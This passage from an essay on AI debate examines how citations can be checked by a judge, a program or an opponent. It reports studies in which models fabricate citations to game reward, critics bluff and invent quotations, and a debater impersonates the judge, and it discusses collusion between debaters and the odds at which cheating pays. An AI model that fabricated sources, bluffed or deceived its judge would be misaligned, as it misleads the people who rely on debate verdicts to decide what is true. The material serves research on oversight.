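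Nobody has measured *g* or *L* in a debate, so these figures show only how the calculation works. It assumes that the debater knows the citation is false, knows the odds and cares only about winning. It also assumes that the judge chooses pages unpredictably, recognises a false citation on opening the page and always imposes the penalty.

Relaxing these assumptions mostly means the judge has to check more citations. If it recognises only half of the false citations it opens, it has to open four of the 12 to have a one-in-six chance of catching any given false one. It is likely to miss some misattributed citations, since a judge reading a page quickly may not notice that the page doesn't support the claim.

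A debater with a weak case is also harder to deter, because it has less to lose. If the false side would win only 30% of the time without the citation, detection can lower its chance of winning by at most 30 percentage points. The threshold then rises to one in four, or three checks out of 12. A larger penalty has to come from outside the debate, for instance by reducing the debater's reward in training.

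Random checks discourage the use of many false citations more than the use of one. If a debater uses two false citations and gains 0.20 from them, two checks will find at least one 32% of the time, which is above the 29% threshold. A single well-placed false citation is therefore more tempting.

Mistaken checks also make the verdicts more random. Suppose the checker wrongly fails 10% of good citations. An honest debater who undergoes two checks then has a 19% chance of an undeserved penalty, which lowers its chance of winning by about 0.095 on average, nearly as much as the false citation was worth. The threshold for cheating doesn't change, because a dishonest debater runs the same risk of a false alarm on its good citations.

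Some evidence suggests that AI systems can benefit from false citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a simple scoring model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored answers from models with post-training (the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and please raters) higher 86% of the time, because those answers contained more citations. The scoring model resembles a judge who counts sources without opening them.

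Naboulsi also found that merely asking for citations can cause fabrication. Across 12 versions of open models, the request sharply increased fabrication in those with post-training but not in those without it, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. The effect was partly specific to citations, because asking for a longer answer did not increase fabrication as much. Naboulsi concludes that the models may be exploiting a flawed reward or just following the instruction to cite. Either way, a citation rule may lead a debater without good sources to invent some.

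### Judge, program or opponent

The judge, a program and the opponent can all check citations, but they have different costs and make different mistakes.

| Checker | Cost | Incentive | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | High, since each page takes time to read | No reason to favour a side, but a reason to hurry | Picks an unimportant claim, or reads too much into a confirmed detail |
| Program | Low enough to check every citation | No stake in the result | Fails a good source that it can't find, or passes an accurate quotation that misleads |
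| Opponent | Low for the judge, since the opponent does the reading | Wants to find faults, and gains from inventing them | Accuses an honest debater |

Of the possible checkers, only the judge has to understand how a source affects the verdict, but people rarely open sources unprompted. A judge without guidance must also guess which of a dozen citations matters, and the fictional-worlds experiment shows how poor the results can be.

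A program can check every citation, so it doesn't have to choose which ones to check. Its errors are a concern mainly when its verdicts trigger automatic penalties. Naboulsi used an AI model with web search to decide whether cited works existed. When its searches worked poorly, the model couldn't confirm some real works and leaned towards calling them fabricated. Automatic penalties based on such verdicts would punish some innocent debaters, and those who cite obscure but genuine sources would probably suffer most.

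The opponent has the strongest reason to look for the citation that matters. It can also point the judge or the program to a single page, which makes each check more useful than a random one.

### Checks that the opponent triggers

*RLAC* (2025) describes a training method built on this principle. One AI model writes a short biography. A second model, the critic, flags one claim in it as wrong, and a separate program checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. If it is right, the writer gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

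The researchers compared this with a method that checks every fact. For eight-sentence biographies by the model Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% before training to 88.9% with the critic and 86.7% with exhaustive checking. Training with the critic took about 77,000 checks, while exhaustive checking took about 439,000, 5.7 times as many. Well-chosen checks can apparently replace a much larger number of indiscriminate ones, at least in training a model to write more accurately.

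The method depended on a reliable program. When the researchers replaced its rulings with random ones, a smaller writer ended up slightly less accurate than before training. The critic also had to keep learning. When it stayed the same, the writer learned to avoid the kinds of error it looked for, partly by stating fewer facts. By the end, 81% of the facts this critic picked out were correct.

Even the critic that kept learning was wrong in about 60% of its accusations by the later rounds. It was still right roughly twice as often as random choice would have been, because only about 18% of the facts in the smaller writer's biographies were wrong after training. An accusation alone is weak evidence, so the judge needs someone to open the page and check.

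Without such a ruling, critics learn to make accusations that sound convincing. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker judge. As a critic, the model learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language. In debates with four turns, it would first agree that a solution looked correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even as the solutions continued to improve.

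Google DeepMind saw similar behaviour in its debate training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to act both as Alice, who solves a problem, and as Bob, who criticises her solution. A smaller Gemini model was the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob often bluffed, made up quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Instructing Bob to be an "Honest Broker" made no lasting difference, because the training rewarded him for winning.

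Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept some of this. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. Since developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training, they don't mind if Bob lies, as long as Alice's answers improve. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who uses the debate to decide what to believe, because false accusations can then lead to a wrong verdict.

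Several measures can restrain a dishonest accuser. The DeepMind researchers had to limit Bob's criticism to 150 words because he otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. They also found that, with the weakened judge, letting Alice reply improved both the judgments and her accuracy. In web debates, a program could check the accuser's quotations as it does the other side's, which would catch invented ones. Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for criticism that the other side can show to be spurious, which school debate already uses.

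### Evidence rules in school debate

Competitive debaters have long argued from sources that their judges haven't read. In the United States, the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) makes debaters responsible for all the evidence they introduce. They must name the author and year aloud, and show the original source if the opponent or judge asks. They can show the live web page, or a copy of the cited page with the pages before and after it. The neighbouring pages make it easier to see whether a quotation is out of context.

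The manual treats two kinds of violation as especially serious:

- Distortion means adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion, such as removing "not".
- Non-existent evidence includes a source that the debater can't or won't produce, a source that doesn't contain the cited evidence, and a paraphrase with no original to check it against.

A debater who suspects either can make a formal allegation. The judge should then stop the round and examine the evidence. If the allegation is right, the offender loses the round and faces disqualification from the tournament. A debater who couldn't produce a source during the round may avoid disqualification by producing it within 20 minutes of the round's end, but still loses the round. If the allegation is wrong, the accuser loses the round.

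Debaters can also question a source's credibility without making a formal allegation. The judge treats this like any other argument, so calling a study weak or unrepresentative carries no special risk. The severe penalties apply to faults that a judge can confirm by looking at the page.

The penalty for a failed accusation discourages bluffing, but less so for debaters who expect to lose. If we ignore disqualification, a debater gains by accusing the other side only if the judge is more likely to uphold the accusation than the debater is to win without it. A debater who expects to win 80% of the time should therefore be at least 80% sure that the judge will uphold the accusation, while one who expects to win only 10% of the time can risk a much weaker one. If the judge reads the page correctly, a groundless accusation just ends a debate that the accuser would probably have lost, but a judge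 who makes mistakes can uphold it and reverse the correct result.

The COVID-19 debates used a milder version of these rules. Rahman and colleagues told their AI debaters to look for sources that countered the opponent's claims, and warned them of "deductions for unsupported claims or misrepresented evidence". But the judges couldn't open the sources, so they couldn't reliably tell whether a debater had misrepresented one, and the warning could deter only a debater who didn't realise that the judges couldn't check.

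The school rule that a debater automatically loses for misquoting a source would be harmful in AI debate. In a school contest, the verdict is meant to reward the better debater, so it makes sense for a cheat to lose. In AI debate, people use the verdict to learn which answer is right, and a debater with the right answer can still cite badly. The judge would then sometimes have to endorse the wrong answer. It would be better to remove the bad citation, let the judge decide on the remaining evidence and penalise the debater separately in training.

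The same separation could apply to failed accusations. The accuser would lose some reward, but the judge would still decide the question on its merits. The penalty should probably be smaller than the one for a false citation, since even a well-trained critic is often wrong and a severe penalty could deter critics from raising justified doubts.

This suggests a division of labour in which a program looks up every source and checks every quotation against its source, the opponent reads for context and challenges the citations that matter most, and the judge opens only the pages in dispute. The program should flag a source it can't find for further checking, but should not impose a penalty by itself. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination in debates on open questions.

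The arrangement also requires an opponent that tries to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned AI systems could collude to fool the judge, in which case neither would report the other's false citations. Even without colluding, two copies of one model might miss the same errors. A few random checks would still help, since they could catch errors the opponent doesn't report.

### Refusing outside references

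Another option is to give no credit for outside sources, so that nobody has to check them. DeepMind did this in its debate training on competition mathematics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the judge that Alice could use standard facts from an undergraduate degree without proof. If she relied on an advanced theorem, a paper or a blog post without completely proving the cited result, the judge was to treat her solution as incorrect. They also warned the judge that she might cite results that don't exist. Neither the debaters nor the judge could search the web to look up a reference.

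Debate training did better than training Alice alone with the same judge. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, and with debate it stayed near its peak instead of declining. But the researchers did not separately test the judge's rule of refusing references, and that rule removes only one source of unearned authority. The judge had the same rule when Alice trained alone, and she still learned to fool it with authoritative language and comments that pretended to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or Bob in almost every solution.

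The rule on references can also count against a correct answer. Alice may reach the right number by using a real theorem that is too advanced to prove in the space available. A judge who followed the rule would have to reject her answer, even though the judge's main task was to decide whether her final answer was correct.

This drawback is fairly minor in competition mathematics, because the problems are meant to be solvable with standard methods. A proof also contains everything a reader needs to check it, so the judge doesn't have to trust anyone's report of what happened elsewhere. If Alice replaces a citation with a proof, the judge can follow the steps, and Bob can point to any that fail.

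On questions of fact, a debater usually can't replace the source with an argument. Suppose a debater says that in a trial, health workers in cloth masks had more infections than those in surgical masks. The debater can set out the statistical calculation in full, and the judge can check it without a reference. But the infection counts have to come from the people who ran the trial, and reasoning can't show whether the debater has reported them correctly. If the judge refuses the reference, the opponent has no page to check and the judge has only the debater's word for the counts.
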